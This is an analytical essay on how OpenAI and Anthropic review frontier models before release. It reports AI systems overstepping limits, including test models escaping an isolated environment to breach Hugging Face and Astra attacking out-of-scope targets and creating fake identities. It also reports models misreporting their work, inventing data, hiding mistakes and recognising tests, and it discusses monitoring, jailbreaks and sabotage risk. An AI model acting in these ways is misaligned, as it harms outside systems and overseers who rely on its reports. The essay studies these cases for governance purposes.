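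OpenAI gave up the fixed level that the result had to reach. In 2023 it planned to find the score by repeating the capability tests on the model with its safeguards switched on. By 2025 it considered this approach flawed, with good reason. A model that refuses every test question looks harmless, even if an attacker could get round the refusals with a day's work. Examining each safeguard separately gives better evidence, but without a fixed level, the decision depends more on the judgement of the people who review that evidence.

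OpenAI also narrowed its tests. In 2023 it had said it would test versions of a model specially trained for each kind of misuse. Version 2 of the framework instead matches the tests to the access users will have, and calls for such training in cases like the release of a model's weights. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, wrote on X that OpenAI was "quietly reducing its safety commitments", although he was glad to see the framework updated. The narrower tests fit the threat from ordinary users quite well, but they would understate the danger if someone stole the weights.

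Dropping the monthly report and the independent audits is harder to defend. The report was a scheduled review, and the audits would have given outsiders some assurance about evidence that OpenAI itself collects and judges.

### When a rival releases first

Version 2 also has a marginal risk clause, under which OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires in an area if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability in that area and no comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the release and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support the claim that they are.

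Critics thought the clause would encourage developers to compete by weakening their safeguards. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, told Goldman and Kahn that "the race to the bottom is speeding up", and Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, said the clause showed that competitive pressure governs the company's decisions. The conditions address part of this objection. If two companies both followed such a clause, neither could go below the other, so they couldn't keep lowering their safeguards in response to each other. The danger comes from a developer that follows no such rule. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99% of dangerous requests and a careless rival's stop 60%. OpenAI could then lower its own to anything above 60%, as long as it judged that the overall risk would hardly change, which would be easy to argue once attackers could use the rival's model instead.

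The clause is also hard to square with the thresholds. OpenAI decides whether a model has reached High in biology by comparing it with the tools of 2021, a baseline that stays fixed however many dangerous models other companies release, but the safeguards for that model can change with what competitors do. Even when OpenAI doesn't invoke the clause, SAG considers rivals' releases and their known safeguards in judging whether OpenAI's own safeguards are sufficient, and the duty to make a public announcement doesn't clearly extend to that judgement. SAG could therefore make a small allowance for competitors in an ordinary review without anyone outside the company hearing of it.

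### GPT-4 in India

Most of what outsiders know about how OpenAI's reviews work in practice comes from leaks, a lawsuit and one unusually frank post-mortem. A review that quietly improved or delayed a model would leave little trace, so the public record probably overrepresents failures.

OpenAI had a process for reviewing models before release before it had a Safety Advisory Group (SAG). Microsoft (2023), its largest investor at the time, told the UK government about a joint *Deployment Safety Board* whose processes the two companies had established in 2021. The companies agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model's first release or its use in another product. The board reviewed several frontier models, including GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023.

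Microsoft nevertheless tested a version of GPT-4 on users in India without the joint board's approval. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of a book excerpt by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, recounts that Altman did not tell OpenAI's directors about the test. In the winter of 2022 he also told them that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one.

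In May 2026, Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI until the end of 2024, testified in court about the Indian release, which had gone ahead without approval. The lawsuit was brought against OpenAI by Elon Musk, who co-founded the company and now runs a rival. According to Courthouse News, Campbell considered the release a sign that OpenAI was not upholding its safety processes. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* adds that she did not think the model itself posed a huge risk, but thought the company needed to establish reliable habits before the technology became more powerful. Questioned by OpenAI's lawyers, she agreed that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's company.

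Microsoft had earlier given a different account. It told Semafor in a 2023 statement that it had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, using "earlier models". This describes how the tests began, so it does not rule out a later test with GPT-4.

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified in the same case about another attempt to avoid a review. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports her sworn testimony that Altman told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board. Asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she said no. The jury rejected Musk's claims that month (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026), but the suit was about OpenAI's move away from its non-profit origins, so the verdict doesn't settle whether Murati's account or Campbell's is right.

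The directors dismissed Altman in November 2023, and he returned within days. Toner later said that he had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes, as Fortune (2024) reported. Bret Taylor, who chaired the new board, replied that a law firm's review had found that the directors did not act out of concern about product safety. That finding does not settle whether Altman had told them the truth about the safety processes.

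By these accounts, the Deployment Safety Board was bypassed, and the directors who could have objected did not know. The 2023 framework, published a month after Altman's dismissal, addressed this by giving the directors the relevant papers without their having to ask. The looser wording of 2025 is a real loss because directors can reverse a decision only if they know about it, even though the committee has since gained the power to halt a release.

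### A week to test GPT-4o

SAG's procedure was less than five months old when OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. The Sun Journal, citing three anonymous sources who feared retaliation, reported that members of the safety team had felt pressure to speed through the new tests to meet a launch date set by the company's leaders. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before testing began. Windows Central's *OpenAI reportedly sent RSVPs for GPT-4o's launch party even before testing began* reports that the team finished its tests in under a week.

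OpenAI's spokesman acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff but denied that the company had cut corners. The Sun Journal reported that OpenAI also said it had prepared with dry runs, had a fallback plan and had warned SAG. If so, the company had at least planned for the short schedule, and rehearsal can make a week of testing more productive.

Hurrying the review of GPT-4o probably did not change the result. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that even its most advanced models had so far been unable to pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, with or without safeguards. If that is right, a slower review would also have cleared GPT-4o. The same schedule would be much riskier for a model close to a threshold. If a model is far enough past a threshold that a full set of tests would detect it 80% of the time, and hurrying makes the tests half as sensitive, the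 formula used by Bova and colleagues puts the chance of detection at 55%.

The launch date also matters because staff who have been invited to a launch party know which result the company expects. A tester with an ambiguous finding then has to argue for disrupting a public plan, much as Thiokol's engineers did the night before Challenger's launch. Outsiders couldn't check the work at the time either, because OpenAI didn't publish the *system card*, its public report on the model's tests and risks, until August 2024, about three months after the launch.

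### The update that flattered its users

OpenAI published version 2 of the framework on 15 April 2025. Ten days later it finished releasing the sycophantic GPT-4o update, which had passed its review despite some testers' doubts.

In its post-mortem, OpenAI said it had combined several changes, each of which had looked like an improvement when tested alone. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers as a training signal. People often approve of answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believed the new signal had weakened the one that kept flattery in check.

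Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's skills and safety, had experienced testers talk with it, and let a small share of users try it. OpenAI had not specifically asked the testers to look for flattery. It later described its decision to release as "the wrong call".

The testers had only an impression to set against the numbers supporting release. Roger Boisjoly was in a similar position when he could not quantify the effect of cold on the shuttle's O-rings. OpenAI's numbers were also misleading because they reflected user approval, which was part of what had gone wrong.

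Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework did not clearly require SAG to examine the update, which brought no obvious jump in biological, cyber or research ability. OpenAI had just removed persuasion from the tracked risks and would now handle it through usage rules and monitoring. In Goldman and Kahn's report, Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called the removal a mistake, while an unnamed safety researcher thought it reasonable because persuasion is hard to test before release. Keeping the category would probably not have stopped the update, because a "high" score in 2023 required a model to be as persuasive as someone able to change the course of a whole country. A chatbot that praises bad ideas is far less persuasive than that.

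The rollback worked reasonably well. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April to reduce the flattery. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Under OpenAI's new rule, deception, unreliability, made-up answers or a bad personality can block a launch, even if the company can't measure the problem precisely and tests with users look good. OpenAI also said that it would explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch, let some users try new versions early and add tests for sycophancy. A tester's unease can now count against a favourable score, which it did not do in April. But the rule is separate from SAG's procedure, which has written reports and defined findings. Someone at OpenAI still has to decide how much unease justifies a delay, and in 2025 outsiders could not know whether the answer would change for an important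 launch.

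## OpenAI's Astra decisions in 2026

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated Critical in cybersecurity. On 28 September it withheld the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had done worse than its predecessor in tests of whether it described its actions honestly and stayed within its authority. In July, before either decision, other OpenAI models had broken into another company's systems during a test that OpenAI's release reviews did not clearly cover.

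### The Hugging Face breach

In July, OpenAI was testing how well two models, the recently released GPT-5.6 Sol and one still in development, could attack computer systems. The tests ran in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet, and some tasks were deliberately impossible, according to Profile.ru's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности*. The models found flaws in OpenAI's own infrastructure and used them to get online. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to find data that would help with the tasks. They reached a limited set of data and several accounts. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that more than 1,000 agents, or copies of a model working by themselves, were involved.

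OpenAI had rated Sol High in cybersecurity, not Critical, so the Preparedness Framework did not require safeguards during the model's development. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), later tests suggested that the safeguards on the company's public products would have prevented the breach. OpenAI's customers were therefore using a better-protected version of Sol than its own testers. A release review assesses what might happen once a model is in use, but by 2026 collecting the evidence for that review had itself become dangerous. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) stated that risk assessments "may" take place during development, so it allowed but did not require a review of the test environment.

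OpenAI found a related gap when it gave some employees access to a model trained to work on hard problems for long periods. The model failed in ways that the tests before deployment had missed. The company paused access and built new tests from those failures (OpenAI, *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, 2026).

After the breach, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models on research tasks that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then assessed these tasks one at a time before letting them resume, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

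### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

Astra played no part in the breach. But on 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical ability in the unreleased model. It had reached that conclusion the night before, based on a few days of internal tests and expert judgement.

A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit *zero-days* (flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about) of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a broad goal.

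OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, which included isolated test environments and limits on network access. It had not established that Astra was Critical, but it began to treat the model as if it were. This put the burden of proof on the people who wanted to continue, whereas before Challenger's launch it had fallen on those who wanted to stop.

On 18 August, OpenAI announced a wider pause. For two weeks it had stopped *reinforcement learning*, in which a model earns rewards for good results, on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. Many Astra tasks were also waiting to move to more secure environments, and OpenAI moved safety research first. Help Net Security reports that the new standards caused significant costs and delays, though OpenAI did not quantify them.

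Part of the added burden is public. OpenAI now monitored all tool-using training and testing of models at Sol's level or above, which added about 20% to the computing power needed to run them. If an alert suggested a serious violation, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. This is a triggered review whose deadline favours caution, because the work stops if time runs out. The FDA's deadlines, by contrast, may have encouraged approval.

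OpenAI also said in August that it would revise the Preparedness Framework, the rules under which it was about to make its hardest release decision so far. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) described this as a complete rewrite of an outdated rulebook, while Help Net Security described a more modest update that would bring together the safeguards for training and deployment.

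OpenAI did not say in its August announcements who ordered the pauses, whether the Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, or whether anyone disagreed.

On 1 September, OpenAI said that Astra met the Critical threshold. The model had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. Astra again did much better than Sol, and during the test it found and used two zero-days. In expert-led trials, it escaped the protections of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user account full control.

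These published examples involve only a few systems, while the first condition refers to "many". OpenAI may have had more evidence than it published, or it may have chosen the stricter rating because it was in doubt. The second would have been a cautious choice, since the stricter rating brought stricter duties.

### Releasing a Critical model

The framework allowed OpenAI to release Astra if its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI identified two possible causes of such harm, people misusing the model and the model taking harmful actions that nobody had authorised.

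OpenAI relied on refusals, automatic filters and later detection of abusive accounts to counter misuse. In tests with *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for Sol. This is a large improvement, but OpenAI could not rely on refusals alone because a determined attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be about 59%. Real attempts aren't independent, and the filters might stop a request that the model accepts.

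To test for unauthorised actions, OpenAI used the hardest tasks from the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face breach and added *honeypots*, fake targets that a model might attack instead of solving its task. Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to reach them in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI's announcement does not give the number of tests. If there were 100, for example, Astra's true rate could still be as high as about 3%. In a larger simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

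OpenAI also made monitoring a condition of release. An automated system checks Astra whenever it uses tools for a customer and can stop an action that looks unauthorised. OpenAI acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol, so the safeguard was less dependable for Astra, the more dangerous model.

On 3 September, OpenAI began a broad release with advanced cybersecurity functions held back. A small group of testers would get those functions first, followed by members of Daybreak Blue, a programme for defensive security work. Combining refusals with different levels of access comes close to releasing a model's abilities one at a time, as long as the model reliably refuses. In November, OpenAI used a similar arrangement for GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model also rated Critical, and gave it only to vetted customers. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*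 reports that the model had helped develop working attacks on 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, 588 of them previously unknown. Finding such flaws first would be as valuable to an attacker as it is to defenders.

The review briefly delayed parts of Astra's development and release. Less than four weeks passed between OpenAI's first warning about Critical ability and the launch. The company had restarted its largest training run on 28 August, after putting new security requirements in place, although some smaller experimental runs remained paused. OpenAI warned that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt users' legitimate work, including defensive security. A new round of red-teaming was still under way when OpenAI declared the safeguards sufficient on 1 September. The decision would have been easier to trust if the testing had finished first, although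 the unfinished testing does not make it wrong.

### The British government's tests

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, and its results were less reassuring. In simulated cybersecurity work, Astra completed an unauthorised *supply-chain attack*, which reaches its victims through software they rely on, in 29.2% of runs. The rate was 6.3% for Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, which AISI tested less extensively. Eastern Eye reports that Astra sometimes created fake identities to deceive developers. In some runs it continued to attack simulated targets even though its instructions ruled out any target not listed as in scope.

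These results are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's. Both sets of tests ran without the usual safeguards, yet Astra did much better than Sol with OpenAI's honeypots and much worse in AISI's simulations. Some of the difference may arise because AISI counted only completed attacks, so a more skilful model would have a higher rate even if it were no more inclined to attack. If both models had attempted an attack in 35% of runs, and Astra had succeeded in 83% of its attempts and Sol in 18%, the rates would be almost exactly those that AISI reported. OpenAI had also modelled its honeypots on the Hugging Face breach, so they were a good test of whether it had fixed that failure but a weaker guide to others.

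Greater skill does not fully explain Astra's out-of-scope actions. In some runs, Astra identified an action in its reasoning as outside the permitted scope and took it anyway, for example because it seemed harmless. AISI cautioned that signs of a simulation could have influenced some of this behaviour, but still counted the actions as failures to follow instructions.

The 29.2% figure is weak evidence of how often Astra would do this in public use, where safeguards are in place and few customers set it such tasks. But it weakens OpenAI's claim that Astra reliably stays within its authority, which was an important part of the case for release. It is unclear from press accounts whether OpenAI had AISI's results by 3 September. If it did, a good decision record would explain why the results did not change the decision.

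### Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's statements became more cautious after the launch. On 16 September it published six reports of unauthorised or unexpected behaviour by its models, including attempts to hide mistakes and invent data. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* quotes the company as doubting that the industry could responsibly continue at full speed for much longer without better monitoring and alignment (how reliably a model does what people intend).

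Four days later, a research model in training got through a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Training resumed on 1 October with the models disconnected from the internet, as The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports. OpenAI later said it had given up competitive ground to make this pause, according to РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*.

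GPT-6.1 Astra was a different model from the ones in that pause. OpenAI had planned to launch it in October in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding agent, but said on 28 September that it would not. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and telling users what work it had done. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, a blog post by thezvi, quotes further details from the Wall Street Journal, which broke the story. The model didn't always tell users truthfully what it had or hadn't done, went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

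The new version also improved on its predecessor by being less likely to give up before finishing a task. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, Jain said it was difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. The two aims can easily conflict because an agent trained to overcome obstacles may treat a missing permission as another obstacle.

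Holding the model back put OpenAI at a disadvantage. OpenAI announced the decision the day before its annual developer conference, an obvious occasion to show off a new model, and thezvi thought it left Anthropic with a clear lead at the top of the market. But the disadvantage was limited, because GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old and OpenAI hoped to train future models from the same base.

### Why OpenAI released one and held the other

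OpenAI seems to have based the two decisions on different rules. For GPT-6 Astra, it applied the Preparedness Framework, under which it measures dangerous abilities and the safeguards against them. Jain's reasons for withholding GPT-6.1 Astra concerned the model's behaviour. They fit the rule, adopted after the flattering GPT-4o update of 2025, that deception or unreliability can block a launch. The framework gave little help with such problems because in 2025 OpenAI had classed long-range autonomy and the undermining of safeguards as research categories rather than tracked abilities, to which the High and Critical thresholds apply.

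The comparison with the previous model also differed, as the table shows. The table includes GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on 17 November. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes the model's test results from its system card.

| Model | Decision | Behaviour in OpenAI's tests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Released 3 September | Better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting restrictions and staying within scope |
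| GPT-6.1 Astra | Withheld 28 September | Worse than GPT-6 Astra at staying within scope and reporting its actions honestly |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Released 17 November | Similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports |

The third row rules out a strict policy of refusing to release any model that behaves worse than the last one, though the first two rows fit such a policy. Leaving known obstacles out of a report is close to one of the faults that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra, yet OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with that fault. The fault may have been milder this time, or improvements elsewhere may have outweighed it. OpenAI has spoken of a "bar" but hasn't published what it is, so outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.2 Astra met the same one.

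GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested, and thezvi argues that similar scores therefore mean OpenAI is losing ground. The worry is reasonable, but some evidence counts against it. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often reason about what a test is for. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, which is the opposite of what we would expect if they were behaving well because they were being tested. Models with better test scores also tended to behave better in real use. OpenAI's tests are therefore probably still useful for comparing versions, even if they can't show how often a model will misbehave.

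According to thezvi, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told CNBC that decisions like withholding GPT-6.1 Astra were a normal part of the business and that the model would not have been good for users. If he is right, the decision is weaker evidence of OpenAI's caution than it first appears. Customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work, so safety and commercial interest both favored withholding it. The GPT-4o update was a harder test of a review because users liked it.

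Much of OpenAI's reasoning remains private. Jain told the Wall Street Journal that GPT-6.1 Astra had done worse in two safety evaluations, but the newspaper's report did not identify them, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. Press accounts don't give the scores or the limits that the model missed, and they don't mention any recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group or any role for the board's safety committee. Jain explained the decision but may not have made it.

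Outsiders also depend on OpenAI to disclose incidents that might cast doubt on its decisions. The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* reports that the company acknowledged some incidents, including an intrusion into the software repository RubyGems, only after others had reported them. In November, California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general alleged 80 incidents showing a "loss of control" and accused the company of putting growth ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has tested those claims yet, but the case may bring out internal records, as Elon Musk's lawsuit did.

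Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for withholding the model but objects that a private company should not make such a decision. The two Astra decisions support his objection, whether or not both were right, because OpenAI wrote the rules, ran most of the tests, judged the results and chose what to publish.

### Safety cases before training

On the day it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI also proposed moving its reviews to an earlier stage. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be full safety cases, but OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star". It admitted that an AI safety case would be hard to make as rigorous as one for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of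 ability brings behaviour that nobody designed.

The proposed documents would cover how the company contains and monitors the model during training, how it measures alignment, and whether the training tasks reward the wrong behaviour. If a task rewards a finished result no matter how the model obtained it, the model may learn to cheat. Checking for this before a run is much closer to the safety case that Feakins and colleagues wanted, which begins with design.

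According to thezvi, the guidelines also call for the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist to approve the decision. They call for dissent to be recorded through *pre-mortems*, in which people imagine that a project has failed and explain why. A written objection would be harder to lose than the one from Thiokol's engineers. The company should also be able to pause a run and return to an earlier version of the model.

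thezvi would add the board and ordinary technical staff to the list of approvers, because the three named people all belong to the same level of management. This is a fair criticism, especially as the research lead has an obvious interest in seeing the run continue. He also wants OpenAI to treat an attempted violation as an incident even if a safeguard stops it or the model gives up. NASA's experience with O-rings that were damaged but held supports him.

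By November, according to The Insider, OpenAI required an approved safety case for every research task in which a model acts as an agent. Because the rule covers tests as well as training, it closes much of the gap that the Hugging Face breach exposed. But a laboratory runs a great many such tasks, and if staff must approve a case for each one, they may start copying the last one, which is how "paper safety" begins. A shorter form for low-risk tasks, like Google's for low-risk launches, would help, but after July OpenAI has reason to be wary of deciding too quickly that a task is routine.

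OpenAI gathers evidence for these cases by tracking signs of misbehaviour during training, observing models at work inside the company, and having other AI agents search for situations in which a model misbehaves. It uses the signs from training to decide whether to continue, change or pause a run. The agents' searches have caught models using other people's credentials to finish a task and replacing lost records with invented ones. OpenAI acknowledges that its monitors may miss some failures, and that evidence that justified confidence in one generation of models may not be enough for the next.

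### A review at each stage

On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described a procedure that requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal deployment, and another before external deployment. During research, the main protection is containment, and training environments have no live internet access. Once a model is deployed internally, employees can connect it to the internet, their Slack messages and the company's code, according to IT之家. Containment is then much less effective, so OpenAI relies more on monitoring and on the model's alignment, which it tests beforehand. External deployment adds the risk of misuse by the public.

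The review before internal deployment is the most important addition because it addresses the governance gap that Stix and colleagues pointed out in 2025. OpenAI had begun to fill this gap with GPT-6 Astra by requiring the model to pass an alignment evaluation before employees could use it. But a review between stages would not by itself have prevented the Hugging Face breach, which happened within the research stage. The safety case for each task and the stronger containment address that danger more directly.

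OpenAI does not appear to have published the promised new version of the Preparedness Framework by early December 2026. It was still using the High and Critical thresholds when it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, rating the model Critical in cybersecurity and High in AI self-improvement. The reviews of training and internal use therefore rest largely on company posts and internal rules. Outsiders noticed the commitments OpenAI dropped in 2025 largely because they could compare the framework's old and new wording, and OpenAI could relax its posts and internal rules without inviting that comparison.

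Competition gives OpenAI a reason to relax its safeguards. On 30 November it proposed that all leading developers be required to show that their safeguards are adequate before crossing each new capability threshold, so that careful companies would not lose business to less careful competitors. RBC-Ukraine reports that developers would first have to prove they can monitor their models well enough. Common rules would help, but OpenAI can follow its own procedure without waiting for them, as it showed when it paused training in September.

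The review before internal deployment may soon matter more than the one before public release. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios their newest unreleased models were more capable and harder to control, and that some might never reach the public. One option under discussion was to keep future frontier models inside the laboratories, in which case they would undergo only the internal deployment review.

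## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

OpenAI attaches most of its reviews to a particular model at a particular stage. Anthropic started similarly in 2023 with its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (RSP), which listed dangerous abilities and the safeguards a model would need before it reached them. Since February 2026 the policy has centred on the *Risk Report*, which covers all of Anthropic's public models together and is published every three to six months. In the same rewrite, the company gave up its promise to stop work unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind. The reports have been more candid than at least one prominent critic expected, but they mostly describe decisions Anthropic has already made.

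### Retesting by compute and by calendar

The first version of the policy grouped safeguards into *AI Safety Levels* (ASLs), with stricter levels for more dangerous models. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The company therefore had to keep testing to know how close it was to that level.

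New tests were due when a model's *effective compute* had grown fourfold, or after three months of improvements made since its main training. Effective compute combines computing power with the efficiency of the algorithms, so tripling both increases it ninefold. The tests had to leave a sixfold buffer, so a model that passed should still need six times its effective compute to become dangerous. After a fourfold increase, when the next tests were due, it should still need 1.5 times its new effective compute to reach the danger level.

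On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) lists four ways it had fallen short of these rules by October 2024. It had finished its latest evaluations three days late. It had changed its tests of autonomous ability without updating the policy, although the policy arguably required an update. Some tests left out basic techniques for improving a model's performance, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. In one field, the tests were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer, because nobody could yet calculate it with confidence. Anthropic judged that none of this had made its models appreciably less safe.

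The three-day delay hardly matters. Omitting the techniques was a more serious lapse because it makes a model look weaker than it is, and readers of the results can't tell by how much. Anthropic thought a large underestimate was unlikely.

Anthropic responded to the late tests by doubling the interval between tests to six months. It argued that the extra three days had produced better tests, and that a three-month cycle kept teams running evaluations when they could have been improving them. The FDA's experience with deadlines gives this argument some support. But the longer interval also halves the number of scheduled tests, and Anthropic should expect outsiders to ask whether it will extend the interval again if it misses another deadline.

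Version 2, which took effect that October, gave Anthropic more room for judgement. Instead of relying on tests fixed in advance, Anthropic had to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. The sixfold buffer became an informal estimate. In March 2025, Anthropic also dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it had models at the level below.

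### Stricter safeguards before proof

Because the policy required an affirmative case, the burden of proof fell on anyone who wanted lighter safeguards. This mattered in May 2025, when Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached the threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic released the model with ASL-3 safeguards, although it had not established that the model required them.

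ASL-3 has a part for deployment and a part for security. For deployment, Anthropic had planned four layers: limits on who gets access, *classifiers* (automatic filters) that check requests and answers in real time, slower monitoring that examines conversations afterwards, and a rapid response to newly found jailbreaks. The security part protects the model's weights from theft. Anthropic narrowed the standard to exclude sophisticated insiders, meaning employees skilled enough to get round its controls. It reasoned that misuse of a weapons-capable model was more likely to come from a jailbreak that many people could use than from a theft by one of a few employees. That argument about likelihood is fair, but Anthropic eased the standard shortly before it first had to meet it.

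The decision was still a good result for the old policy. Anthropic had been building the safeguards since at least the previous October, so it could take the cautious option and release the model anyway. If the safeguards hadn't been ready, taking the cautious option would have required a pause under the policy.

By early 2026, the threshold for models that could fully automate the work of a junior AI researcher had also become hard to apply. Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but wrote that ruling this out was becoming harder and depended on more subjective assessments than it would like. It therefore published a separate report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it found some of the supporting claims weak. Two weeks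 after publishing the sabotage report, Anthropic extended this approach to all its main risks.

### The promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opened with a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. Version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026, has no such commitment. It divides safeguards into those that Anthropic plans to adopt whatever its rivals do and more demanding ones that it recommends for the whole industry but won't promise to follow alone.

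Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. The danger to society depends on what every developer does. If a careful developer stops while others continue with weak safeguards, the least careful set the pace, and the one that stopped loses its ability to do safety research and influence policy. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic acknowledges that the situation it describes has not yet arisen.

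The argument that a pause would make the world less safe depends on how rivals would respond. Suppose Anthropic's models carry a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year and everyone else's together carry 4%. If Anthropic stops and nothing else changes, the total falls from about 5% to 4%. A pause makes the world less safe only if it raises the rivals' risk by more than a quarter, for instance because they lose a competitor whose safeguards they felt obliged to match. That could happen over several years, but it is much less plausible for a pause of a few weeks. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days in September 2026, which suggests a leading company can pause briefly without losing its place.

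Anthropic retained some conditional promises about *highly capable* models, meaning those able to automate AI research. If it has such a model, or will soon, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has "strong evidence" that all competitors with such models can make that case, it will delay until its own precautions match theirs. Neither promise covers the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and some are careless. Both also require strong or clear evidence, so Anthropic is free to proceed when it is uncertain about a rival.

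The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* summarised the new position as a refusal to stop work on a dangerous model once a competitor has released one that is as good or better. The policy is less blunt, and since April 2026 it has stated explicitly that Anthropic may pause in other circumstances and would "strongly consider" doing so. But a company can always choose to pause, and the old promise was valuable because it was supposed to hold even when Anthropic didn't want to.

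thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that Anthropic broke promises on which people had relied, and that this makes future agreements harder both among AI companies and between companies and governments. He names Holden Karnofsky as an advocate of the change, and notes that Karnofsky was not at Anthropic when it made the commitments. He also gives the company credit for announcing the change in advance, since it was not going to keep the promises.

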